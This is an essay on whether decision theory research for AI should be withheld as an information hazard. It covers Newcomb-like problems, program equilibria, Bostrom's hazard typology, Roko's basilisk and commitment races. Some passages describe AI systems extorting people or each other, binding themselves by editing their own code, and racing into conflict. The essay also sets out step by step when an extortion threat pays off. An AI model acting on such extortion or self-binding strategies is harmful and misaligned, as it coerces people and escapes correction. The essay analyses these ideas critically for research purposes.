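# Costs of Secrecy and Information-Hazard Caution in Decision Theory Research for AI

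## Decision theory for AI, and why some of it is withheld

Decision theory is the study of which choice is rational, given an agent's beliefs and goals. The competing theories lead to the same choice in most situations. They lead to different choices in a small family of cases, which philosophers call Newcomb-like problems, where someone else has predicted the agent's choice or reasons in the same way as the agent. Few people ever face such a case in a pure form, but AI systems might face them often, because they are programs, and people can copy a program, run it ahead of time or show its code to another program.

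Some researchers who study decision theory for AI withhold some of their ideas. They fear that ideas about how predictable agents bargain and threaten could do harm once people or AI systems know them, for example by exposing someone to extortion. Critics reply that these harms are speculative and that secrecy itself does harm. Both sides take the underlying theory for granted, and two puzzles cover most of it.

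### Newcomb's problem and the copied prisoner

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives Newcomb's problem in its usual form. An agent faces a transparent box, A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes and left. She put the million in B only if she predicted that the agent would leave A behind. The agent may take both boxes or only B.

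Causal decision theorists hold that one should pick the act whose causal effects are best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the view as taking the dependence of an outcome's probability on the act "to be causal rather than merely evidential". Let q be the probability that B is full. Taking B alone is then worth q × $1,000,000. Nothing the agent does now can change q, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. But the predictor has usually foreseen this choice and left B empty, so the agent usually gets only $1,000.

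Functional decision theorists reject the step that holds q fixed. They think an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it, including in the predictor's model of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to the same sum. If the procedure's output is "take B alone", q is 0.99 and the expected payoff is $990,000. If the output is "take both", q is 0.01 and the expected payoff is $11,000. Taking B alone still has the higher expected payoff at any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

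The second puzzle is the prisoner's dilemma played against an exact psychological copy of oneself. The two players sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that they reason identically. Yudkowsky and Soares use these payoffs:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | agent $0, copy $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | agent $1,001,000, copy $0 | $1,000 each |

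A causal decision theorist notes that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does, and that her act has no effect on the copy. She defects, the copy does the same for the same reason, and each gets $1,000. A functional decision theorist notes that she and the copy cannot make different moves, because the same reasoning produces both. She cooperates because mutual cooperation pays her $1,000,000 and mutual defection pays her $1,000.

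Evidential decision theory, an older view, also favours cooperating here and taking the single box in Newcomb's problem, because learning that one had done so would be good news. To distinguish their theory from it, Yudkowsky and Soares borrow a case in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people both enjoy smoking and develop cancer. An evidential decision theorist gives up smoking because it would be evidence that she has the lesion, but she gains nothing by quitting. Some versions of the theory avoid this result. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning.

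Wei Dai set out a close relative, updateless decision theory, in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which asks the reader to take the place of an AI with access to its own source code. An updateless agent picks the policy, meaning a rule from observations to actions, that is best according to the beliefs it held before it observed anything. Dai's first example is a coin toss. On heads, a predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. If the coin lands heads, causal and evidential agents normally keep their money, even though both would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. An updateless agent pays, because the policy of paying is worth $4,950 per toss on average.

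The same reasoning applies to threats, which is where the worry about harm begins. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a case where Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. Bob then steals something small. Revenge would now take effort and gain Alice nothing, so a causal decision theorist would let it go. On the updateless view, she should follow through, provided people like Bob seldom steal from people who carry out such threats. An updateless agent can therefore make credible threats that a causal reasoner could not. It may be just as firm in refusing to give in to threats, and Yudkowsky and Soares list resistance to blackmail among their own theory's advantages. The definitions alone do not determine what happens when an agent committed to carrying out its threats meets one committed to not giving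 in.

Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* quotes Robert Nozick, who brought the problem to attention in 1969, as finding that people split almost evenly and that each half thought the other was "just being silly". In the large survey of philosophers that Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, 73% of 48 decision theorists would take both boxes and 21% only one, compared with 39% and 31% of 1,071 philosophers in general (*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*). According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), there is still no consensus on which theory captures rational behaviour.

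Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge a decision theory by how well its followers fare. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay, considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. It grants that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars and nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. It still counts taking both as the rational choice, because doing so guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. On this view, the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards an action, however the agent arrived at it, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box.

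### Why AI researchers took this up

People have long complained that Newcomb's problem doesn't explain how the predictor makes its predictions. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, concede that such underdescribed cases may be incoherent, but point out that AI lets one fill in the details. An engineer can run several copies of an AI agent, erase its memory, read its code, or test it in a simulation that it cannot tell from the real thing. They also concede that human intuition remains a poor guide to such cases even when AI supplies the details.

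There is also a safety argument. An agent that wants to constrain its later choices has an incentive to modify itself, and the LessWrong entry on updateless decision theory calls such self-modification inherently risky. By that reasoning, whoever builds a very capable AI system should know which decision theory it follows and whether it will keep following it.

The more everyday concern is how AI agents will treat each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent cleaning up its own town at 3. If both spend at home, each gets 30,000 units. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000. But a fund that spends at home while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and under ordinary game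 theory both funds spend at home.

Suppose AI systems manage the funds and can read each other's code. Mutual cooperation is stable if each program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, because a fund that swaps in a different program gets defection in return. This arrangement is fragile because both funds need identical code. Oesterheld's more robust design cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. The 1% stops the two programs from simulating each other forever. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) instead has each program look for a formal proof about the other's behaviour before it moves.

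Researchers have begun to run such set-ups on real systems. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs that read an opponent's code before playing. They also tested whether models could tell from code which of 239 strategies would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names masked, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled.

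Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested a case closer to the copied prisoner. They told nine language models how similar their opponent was to them, from 0 to 100%, and had them play a single prisoner's dilemma. With no mention of similarity, every model but the oldest defected essentially every time. Six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout, much as a causal decision theorist would, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%. This is weak evidence about what deployed agents would do, since it comes from a toy game with ten samples per decision, and two of the models also responded to similarity scores that were pure noise. But it does show that the choice between decision theories already affects how AI systems behave. Kundu and colleagues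 also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, in which greater capability correlated with more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory.

Most of this work aims to get agents to cooperate, but the same methods can also be used for extortion, as researchers have noted in print. Kovarik and colleagues show that two agents who watch nested simulations of their own encounter can sustain cooperation by punishing any defection they see. They add that one agent could use the same punishment to impose unfair terms, such as demanding to exploit the other whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

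### Two meanings of "information hazard"

People who withhold ideas of this kind usually call them information hazards. The term comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines one as a risk from spreading true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false information, however dangerous.

"Information hazard" has two uses that are easily confused. *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* proposes keeping "infohazard" for information that a person would rather not hear for their own sake, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. It suggests "exfohazard" for information that leaves everyone worse off if it spreads, such as a cheap recipe for making nuclear weapons from household materials, even though knowing the recipe might benefit the average person, who could sell it. Convergence Analysis,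 a research group, objects to narrowing the older term because Bostrom's definition covers both kinds, and harm to the knower is only a subset. The group also proposes saying "potential information hazard" when people have no specific reason to expect harm but think the possibility is worth keeping in mind.

Both senses of "information hazard" apply in decision theory. Acausal extortion is a supposed threat that works because the target predicts the threatener, with no contact between them. If it is possible at all, a person who has never thought about the threatener is safe from it, and learning the idea harms the learner. A method that made AI systems better at extorting one another would be dangerous in the collective sense, though its readers might be unharmed. A warning label that lets people choose not to read on may be enough for the first kind of hazard, as with a spoiler, but it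 is useless against the second, where the danger comes from people who want to read the material.

### The parties and the charge

Academic decision theorists work mostly in philosophy departments, publish in journals and, as the survey suggests, tend to favor causal decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares developed functional decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep its results internal unless it decided to release them. Yudkowsky also started the forum LessWrong in 2009. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* says that discussion of updateless theory and its forerunner, timeless decision theory, became concentrated there. For some years Yudkowsky banned discussion on LessWrong of Roko's basilisk, an argument about extortion by a future AI.

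Other researchers, including some at the Center on Long-Term Risk, study conflict between AI systems and how to prevent it. Their subjects include threats and incompatible commitments, so they have more reason than most to consider what to publish. They still publish work such as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). Emery Cooper began working on it while at the Center, and it went through anonymous review at a large AI conference.

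There are four main objections to withholding research. When only a few people can read a result, fewer people check it, and its mistakes go uncorrected for longer. A community that shares ideas privately becomes hard to enter, and its members hear mostly from one another. An idea that outsiders have never seen can keep seeming important because they can't show that it is trivial or wrong. People deciding whom to fund, hire or believe can't tell how much hidden work there is or whether it is any good.

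LessWrong saw a mild form of the last problem early on. Dai wrote his 2009 post partly because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would soon publish timeless decision theory. A commenter on the post complained that people kept citing the theory as if it were something real, and asked what anyone other than Yudkowsky thought they were talking about. Readers had no full write-up to consult, but by LessWrong's own account Yudkowsky was merely slow to produce one, so the episode isn't evidence against caution in particular.

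Those who favour caution can reply that publication cannot be undone, which is a good argument even if they aren't confident that any hazard is real. Researchers can still release a result they have withheld, so if two colleagues disagree about whether an idea is dangerous, waiting keeps both options open. A later correction may not help, because explaining why a dangerous idea fails also spreads the idea, and Bostrom warns that further discussion can add to the risk even when the idea is already public. He also argues that when the stakes are extreme, even a very unlikely harm can deserve substantial concern.

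How seriously to take this depends on how likely the harm is. In his paper on information hazards, Bostrom doesn't try to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He acknowledges that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist.

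## The kinds of harm that ideas, and their suppression, can do

The harms people fear from decision theory research would arise in different ways, so evidence for one isn't evidence for another, and a precaution against one may do nothing about the rest. Bostrom's typology helps because it separates them. He had a draft of it by 2009, a year before Roko posted his basilisk argument on LessWrong, so he didn't build it around that case.

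### Two ways of sorting hazards

Bostrom sorts hazards once by how the information reaches people and again by the harm it does. He lists six ways for it to reach them:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Once someone suggests using a fission reaction to make a bomb, a well-prepared developer can work out the rest.
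- An attention hazard comes from drawing notice to a potent idea that people could already have found.
- A template hazard comes from an example that others imitate, such as a bad role model.
- A signalling hazard comes from what an act of communication reveals about the person who communicates.
- An evocation hazard comes from the manner of telling. A vivid description can set off mental processes that dry prose would leave alone.

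Most of the feared hazards in decision theory are idea hazards, which are hard to redact. A biologist can often publish a finding without the sequence, but a decision theory paper usually has little content left once the idea is removed.

The list of harms is longer, with more than twenty types ranging from strengthening an enemy to spoiling the end of a film, but only a few are relevant here.

### Extortion and commitment

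The fear of extortion belongs under what Bostrom calls commitment hazard, the risk that learning something will weaken one's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. One of his examples is ordinary blackmail. The target has to believe that the blackmailer holds something damaging, and "so long as the target remains unaware, no blackmail can take place." The other is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can't judge when to swerve, so a rational opponent who sees the blindfold will give way.

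In Dai's coin toss, for example, an ordinary agent no longer has a reason to follow the policy of paying once it learns that the coin landed heads. An updateless agent would pay anyway, so the information doesn't weaken its commitment.

Bostrom describes a similar loss in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the two players don't know when the game will end, each may cooperate to keep the other cooperating. If they know which round is the last, both have an incentive to defect in it. They can foresee this, so they also defect in the round before, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. This reasoning assumes that one player's choice in the last round gives no information about the other's, an assumption functional decision theorists reject when the players reason alike.

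Whether a piece of information does harm depends partly on the decision theory of whoever learns it. This is a reason to be careful, but also a reason to do the research, since it is hard to tell which information is dangerous, and to whom, without studying decision theories.

Roko's argument applies the same logic to an agent that doesn't exist yet. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Roko's basilisk* explains it with two agents, Alice and Bob, who lives later. Bob is a program that does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice knows Bob's source code exactly, so she knows how he will behave before he is built. If she is certain that he will exist, she seems forced to pay. If she had never studied his code, she would have nothing to respond to, and Bob would gain nothing by threatening her.

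Roko put a future AI in Bob's place and people who think about AI in Alice's. He also thought the AI would single out people who had considered his argument, because they could better simulate its code. That resembles another of Bostrom's types, the knowing-too-much hazard, where having some information makes a person a target. In Bostrom's example, the authorities blamed the death of Stalin's second wife on appendicitis. Two doctors refused to sign the false death certificate, and a court later sentenced them to death in a supposedly unrelated trial. But the doctors would have been in danger even if they had never thought about Stalin's motives, whereas acausal extortion requires its victim to reason about the extorter.

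For acausal extortion to work, the threatener must exist at some point and be willing to carry out the threat even though doing so can no longer change what the target did. The target must understand the threatener well enough to predict this, and must be disposed to give in. Critch believes that no powerful information hazards about acausal trade remain once one reasons clearly about it (*Acausal normalcy*, 2023).

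The last condition matters most for deciding how to respond to the hazard. According to the Alignment Forum entry, the best general response appears to be a credible commitment never to give in to blackmail, though nobody has yet formally defined a blackmail-free outcome. If so, explaining both the threat and the reasons to refuse it may protect readers about as well as silence does.

AI systems might meet the conditions more easily than people do, because they could read each other's code and bind themselves by altering their own. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) calls agents that choose purely by expected consequences both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Each does best by committing before it learns what the other has committed to.

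Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These two standard rules for dividing the gains from a deal can give different answers. Many years later the AIs meet and end up in all-out war.

The damage in this story comes from avoiding information. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment will give way to it, so each AI commits itself early, before it knows enough to do so sensibly. Kokotajlo isn't certain this is a big problem. In most ordinary situations reputation prevents it. Even a purely calculating child won't hand over lunch money if that invites more bullying. People are also bad at making binding commitments. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be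 updateless from then on, and he is now glad he couldn't commit to anything.

### Distress

A threat can frighten people even if it wouldn't work. Bostrom uses the term psychological reaction hazard for information that lowers a person's well-being by causing sadness, disappointment or some other reaction. The Alignment Forum entry quotes Yudkowsky's two reasons for banning Roko's post: it might give people "horrible nightmares", and it might give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail. Roko had reported that one person at MIRI, which then had a different name, was having such nightmares.

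Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, reports in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that about once a month the moderators still meet a new user who is worried about Roko's basilisk or something like it. When other users explain why there is no need to worry, the new user comes back with a case that the explanation didn't cover. Raemon's impression is that many of these people are in an anxiety loop and that more analysis keeps it going. He suggests exercise, company, another interesting problem to think about, and a therapist if the fear persists.

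The evidence on how to help distressed readers is thin. Raemon says he doesn't know what works and has never watched anyone go from very worried to not worried. One reader, who had thought about the subject for about ten months, commented that they had spent several days reading about it to confront the fear and ended up feeling stuck. They found one article meant to calm people a bit scarier than they had before. But Raemon knows around 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't troubled by it. Nobody knows what share of readers become distressed, because moderators mostly hear from those who do.

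Evocation hazard also matters here, because writers can present the same argument in very different ways. An example about two programs called Alice and Bob is less upsetting than one about a superintelligence that tortures people who failed to help it, though the logic is much the same. Bostrom notes that for some hazards the solution may be to choose the right format and context. Writers can do this without withholding anything.

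### More dangerous AI, and more people who notice

A development hazard arises when progress in a field leads to new capabilities that have bad consequences, regardless of who is competing at the time. Bostrom's main example is early work in quantum and particle physics, which laid the foundations for the atomic bomb, though many of the physicists had entered the field for the joy of discovery. The equivalent in decision theory would be a result that made AI systems better at extortion. It would do net harm only if someone built it into a real system and the damage outweighed any benefit to cooperation from the same result.

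Researchers disagree about which way that balance goes. *Acausal safety*, a funding bid by Chi Nguyen, Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper on Manifund, a site for charitable projects, proposes to change how AI systems reason about decisions. The three fear that systems that follow causal decision theory, or are bad at decision theory, will be easy to exploit and poor at cooperating. They therefore see leaving AI systems ignorant as a danger in itself. Thomas Larsen, who gave money to the project, thought it promising but called such work "sign uncertain", meaning that even real progress might do more harm than good.

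The bid also mentions a possible later project to keep well-meaning AI systems from learning or revealing harmful information about acausal interactions, for example through a policy on how they answer users' questions. On this view, an AI could be harmed by a commitment hazard or expose others to one.

An attention hazard exists only if someone would misuse an idea and hasn't yet noticed how useful it is. Bostrom explains that an adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm to find the effective ones. If defenders talk mostly about viral attacks, the adversary learns that viruses are a promising place to look. Similarly, papers on how to protect AI systems from threats could show someone which threats to try. But the idea also has to work. Repeating a useless method of extortion may upset more people, but it doesn't make the method more dangerous.

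Suppression can draw attention. An adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom describes Peter Wright's *Spycatcher* as a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. So someone who fears an attention hazard has reason both to say little about the idea and to avoid being seen forbidding it.

| Worry | Type of hazard | What would have to be true | Possible response |
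|---|---|---|---|
| A future AI extorts people who have thought about it | Commitment | The person can predict the AI in detail and would give in; the AI would carry out the threat | Refuse all such threats; explain why refusal works |
| AI systems threaten each other or rush to commit | Commitment | The systems can bind themselves and give in to credible threats; reputation restrains them too little | Study bargaining early; take care over what the systems learn and when |
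| Readers become frightened | Psychological reaction, evocation | Some readers are prone to this kind of worry; a vivid telling makes it worse | Write drily; let readers choose; help those in distress |
| Research makes AI systems more harmful | Development | Someone applies the result, and the harm exceeds the benefit | Delay publication, or work on something else |
| Discussion alerts people who would misuse an idea | Attention | The idea works, and they had not already noticed it | Say little about it and avoid a visible ban |

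### When the argument is false

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard excludes false information, so Roko's basilisk may not qualify. If the argument fails, its conclusion is false, and spreading it does not meet his definition, however much it frightens people.

A failed argument can still be brought under the definition of an information hazard in two ways. The first is through what Bostrom calls ideological hazard, where information does harm by interacting with someone's false or incomplete beliefs. He imagines Bob, who is committed to obeying a scripture and doesn't know that it tells him to drink sea water. Learning this truth could harm him. Likewise, it is true that Roko made his argument and that some people took it seriously, and learning this could harm a reader who already holds the wrong beliefs. But Bostrom adds that when the danger lies in partial information, the best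 response may be to provide more. Silence is then the wrong response to someone who has heard the argument but not the objections.

The other way, which Yudkowsky took, is to say that a better version of the argument might be true. In remarks quoted in the Alignment Forum entry, he says he never thought Roko's version was correct. He deleted the post because he feared that "some unknown variant" might be a real hazard, and because he thought no one would benefit from reading it.

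That fits Convergence Analysis's looser category of a potential information hazard. The group accepts that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe, since a hazard is only a risk. It also warns against applying the label to all biological research. A commenter on the group's explainer suggested measuring how far a potential hazard is from any concrete risk. The unknown variant is far from one, because someone would have to find it, a suitable AI would have to exist and choose to use it, and a person would have to understand that AI well enough to be worth threatening. This distance doesn't eliminate the risk, but it weakens the case for treating the variant like a pathogen's genome.

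### The harms of withholding

The typology also covers harms that secrecy can cause or make worse, including the signalling hazard. Bostrom observes that some topics attract crackpots, and that serious academics avoid them for fear of looking flaky. A good researcher who works on such a topic anyway may have their reputation unfairly damaged. Society also loses, because the ablest people and their sponsors go elsewhere. Others stay but choose less effective methods, such as excessive formalism, because crackpots find these harder to imitate.

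Strange ideas could damage the credibility of decision theory research for AI. The Alignment Forum entry cites Peter Hurford's argument that promoting many strange ideas at once makes people less likely to take any of them seriously, and suggests that ideas like the basilisk may drive away conventional theoretical computer scientists. It also cites Ozy Frantz's reply that looking weird can attract people open to unconventional ideas.

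Caution isn't to blame for all of this, since threats from agents that don't exist yet would sound odd however openly people discussed them. But withholding probably makes it worse when outsiders hear only the strangest fragments. Seeming odd can also lead researchers to say less. The team behind the Manifund bid did not plan much public communication, and gave the esoteric nature of the work, not its danger, as the reason. If serious researchers stay quiet because a subject looks odd, it will continue to look odd. The team later reported that it had drafted 10 to 15 blog posts to explain the field.

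Secrecy also leaves the people who fund or hire researchers knowing less than the researchers do. Bostrom's information asymmetry hazard is the risk that a market fails because one party to a deal has information the others lack; his standard example is the used-car market. He mostly considers cases where new information creates the gap. In research, the gap exists from the start because authors know more about their work than anyone else, and they usually close it by publishing.

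The Manifund bid shows a mild version of this. It argues that the work is urgent and offers an in-depth write-up on the timing to people who ask. Larsen said he supported the bid partly because he had asked several people he trusts a lot, and all of them spoke well of the team. That is a sensible way to choose when the work is hard to assess, and the team has also published a benchmark that anyone can inspect. But a donor without such contacts couldn't have made the same check.

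Norm hazard is harder to observe. Bostrom uses the term for the risk that information will harm social norms that survive only because people expect each other to follow them. In a society with little corruption, for example, honest people do well. But if they come to believe that everyone else is cheating, honesty starts to look foolish, and the society can end up worse for nearly everybody.

Withholding results can weaken the norm that researchers report what they find. If readers learn that some researchers withhold results, they can no longer tell whether a gap in the literature means that nobody found anything or that somebody found something and withheld it. Other researchers may then feel freer to withhold their own results.

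This objection doesn't apply to every secret. Bostrom lists many that people accept, including the anonymity of patients and reviewers and the blinding of drug trials. Those exceptions to openness have fairly clear limits, and outsiders know roughly what is missing and why. "This might be dangerous" is a reason for secrecy without such limits, so an exception for speculative hazards seems more likely to spread.

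Openness can damage discussion as well. Bostrom cites a study which found that publishing detailed transcripts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee meetings discouraged members from voicing dissent and seemed to lower the quality of debate. People may criticise a half-formed idea more frankly in private, so closed conversation doesn't always reduce criticism, especially if publication follows.

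### Two attitudes to dangerous knowledge

Bostrom accepts that information hazards exist but says the best response to one is often no response. He thinks the benefits of information may be so large that society invests too little in it even after counting the harms, and that ignorance is often the greater danger. Where a response is necessary, the options include secrecy and putting less effort into looking for certain kinds of information.

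He ends with two opposed attitudes and doesn't choose between them. One is to take the harms seriously, stop treating the pursuit of truth as beyond question, and ask which areas of knowledge to promote, leave alone or impede. The other is to accept that true information can do harm and still support free inquiry, because attempts to restrict it are also dangerous. He warns that restrictions have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on how insiders use secrets to advance themselves. He also suggests that the best reason for allowing no exceptions to free inquiry may itself be an information hazard, the norm hazard.

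As part of the more restrictive attitude, Bostrom would bring in less prejudiced outsiders to help make the decision, and perhaps give democratic processes more influence over research, because he expects scholars to be biased in favour of their own field. Researchers who withhold their own ideas may be biased too. A dangerous idea is also an important one, so its author may be too ready to believe in the danger. Consulting outsiders means telling them the idea, which is risky if the hazard is serious, but telling a few carefully chosen people is a much smaller step than publishing it.

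## How well supported the claimed hazards are

People make three separate claims about these hazards, which critics often call speculative, and some of the claims are better supported than others. The first is that learning about acausal extortion makes a person a target for it. The second is that publishing decision theory makes AI systems worse at bargaining or better at extortion. The third is that the ideas distress or mislead their readers.

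### Becoming a target

Roko's post of July 2010 was about donors. He suggested that a benevolent superintelligence might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about the risks to humanity's survival and gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw this would give more, which would make a good outcome more likely. Roko thought this was a reason never to build such an AI. His argument has roughly these steps:

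1. A powerful AI will exist one day, and it will prefer that people had done more to bring it about.
2. It will be able to work out how a particular person in the past reasoned, and how she would have responded to a threat.
3. She can predict the AI well enough for its future policy to affect what she does now.
4. If she expects punishment for refusing, she will comply.
5. The AI therefore does better with a policy of punishing refusal, and it will carry the policy out even though it can no longer change the past.
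6. Someone who has never thought about the AI can't respond to its policy, so the AI gains nothing by threatening her. Only people who know the argument are at risk.

Step 6 is what would make the argument an information hazard, and it matters only if the other five hold.

Step 5 depends on the threat's expected value to the threatener. Let g be what the threatener gains if the target complies, c what it loses by punishing a target that refuses, and q the probability that the target complies. The expected value is then qg − (1 − q)c, which is positive only if q is greater than c/(g + c). If g is 10 and c is 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The table uses those values, and its last column gives the value of a bluff, where the threatener never punishes and so never loses c.

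| Chance that the target complies | Threat the AI would carry out | Bluff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 0 |
| 5% | −0.45 | 0.5 |
| 9.1% | 0 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 5 |

If someone always refuses, q is zero, and the threatener can only lose by threatening her. Someone who refuses nine times in ten is still just worth threatening. The value of q above which a threat is worthwhile falls as c, the threatener's loss from punishing, gets smaller. It is about 1% when c is 0.1. A superintelligence might lose very little by punishing, so refusal has to be close to absolute.

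However, the calculation assumes that the target would have done nothing without the threat, and some of the people Roko had in mind were already giving money. If a person has a 50% chance of helping anyway, the threat adds much less, and the threshold rises from 9% to about 55%.

Refusal also protects people only if the threatener can foresee it. If the AI can't tell who would refuse, q is the share of the whole group that would comply, and refusers may suffer because others would comply. But Roko assumes in step 2 of his argument that the AI can tell, and in that case it has no reason to threaten a refuser.

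It is less clear how many people could refuse so firmly. In a LessWrong discussion of threats between AI systems, one participant pointed out that many people give in even to empty threats, citing the threat of hell as an example. Step 4 may well hold for some readers, then, though the argument has more serious problems elsewhere.

Punishing people for what they did before the AI existed would use up resources and change nothing, so an AI that follows causal decision theory would leave them alone. The argument needs an AI that follows something like timeless or updateless decision theory, which might treat its own choice and the target's prediction of it as linked, much as the copied prisoners' moves are. Yudkowsky, who invented timeless decision theory, wrote on Reddit in 2014 that if blackmail is also formalised in this way, most arguments against mutual defection also count against the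 objection that the AI would have no reason to follow through. But an agent's ability to carry out such threats doesn't imply that agents of the same kind would give in to them, and nobody has shown that they would.

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone knows enough to be a target. Under his theory, two agents need to know a good deal about each other even to cooperate willingly. In the version with Alice and Bob, Alice has Bob's exact source code. No superintelligence exists, so nobody has its source code, and a rough idea of what it might want is a poor substitute. Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of no one, himself included, who could make themselves vulnerable to this kind of blackmail even on purpose.

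Without that knowledge, the target can't rule out a bluff. Bluffing saves the threatener (1 − q)c on average, so the AI would do best if people believed in the punishment but it never carried it out. A target who realises this has less reason to comply, so q falls. Human blackmailers can build a reputation for following through, for example by publicly punishing an early refuser, but an AI that doesn't exist yet can't.

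Together, these objections seem to answer Roko's version as it applies to people, but they have not been formally proved. Nobody has fully formalised updateless decision theory, or proved that agents who accept good bargains and ignore blackmail would be in a stable equilibrium. In 2010 Yudkowsky called that equilibrium obvious but said the formal proof was still to come. Part of the difficulty is defining blackmail, because a threat and an offer can both take the form "if you do this, I will do that", and which one it is depends on what would have happened otherwise.

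The objection about knowledge is also weaker for AI systems than for people, because two programs might be able to read each other's code. Yudkowsky said in 2014 that he was leaving out further obstacles to the basilisk in case the ones he had described turned out to be flawed, so other people can't give those unseen obstacles any weight.

### Commitment races

For AI systems, the best-developed worry is the commitment race, in which agents rush to bind themselves before they learn what others have done. Kokotajlo explains in *The Commitment Races problem* that the order in which the agents learn about each other matters, rather than the chronological order of events.

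Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, where two players take turns and the pot grows each turn, but either can end the game by taking the larger share. The players do best together if they wait, but each is tempted to take the larger share first. Similarly, the agents would all gain by learning more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner. Becoming updateless is an extreme case because it amounts to making a great many commitments at once, based on what the agent believes at the time.

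One objection is that people seldom ruin each other in this way. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself by altering its code and could more easily convince others that the commitment was real. Some AI systems might also be hard to retaliate against, and might not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. These are plausible reasons to think AI systems could be worse than people in this respect, but they are not observations of any AI system.

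Yudkowsky's reply uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, both get nothing. An agent that looks only at consequences accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who has committed to demanding $9 gets it. Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, so he would instead accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5 and would have done better to ask for half. He would accept a demand for $9 with a probability just under 5/9, which also gives the proposer less than $5 on average, so committing to the demand earlier doesn't help.

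Under this policy, when someone demands $6, the responder receives about $3.33 on average, compared with the $4 she would get by always accepting. About one time in six, she refuses and both players leave with nothing, but an honest disagreement about what is fair still usually ends in a deal. That is a large improvement on Kokotajlo's two AIs, which go to war because they use different standards of fairness.

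Kokotajlo largely agreed, and expected agents worth calling rational to handle such cases well. He was less confident that the AI systems people build would do so. If developers ask experts for an account of rationality today, he said, they will get causal decision theory, evidential decision theory, or standard game theory, all of which have the weakness. An AI might also acquire the weakness early in its development and be caught in a race before it was clever enough to change.

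Wei Dai doubted that a solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and said he didn't know how to extend Yudkowsky's treatment of one game into a general decision theory. Another participant objected that the policy works only on proposers who respond to incentives. If a proposer has already committed to demanding $6 no matter what, the responder's firmness won't deter it, and she loses the deal some of the time. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a structural problem he doesn't know how to solve, and said he had been describing properties a solution would need.

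In the same exchange, Kokotajlo sounded fairly optimistic. He thought that AI systems as competent as humans at handling commitment races would most likely squabble, perhaps fight occasionally, and then settle on norms and a stable society. He still considered the risk unacceptably high and made it one of his main priorities. The people who have thought hardest about commitment races disagree about how serious the problem is, and none claims to have solved it.

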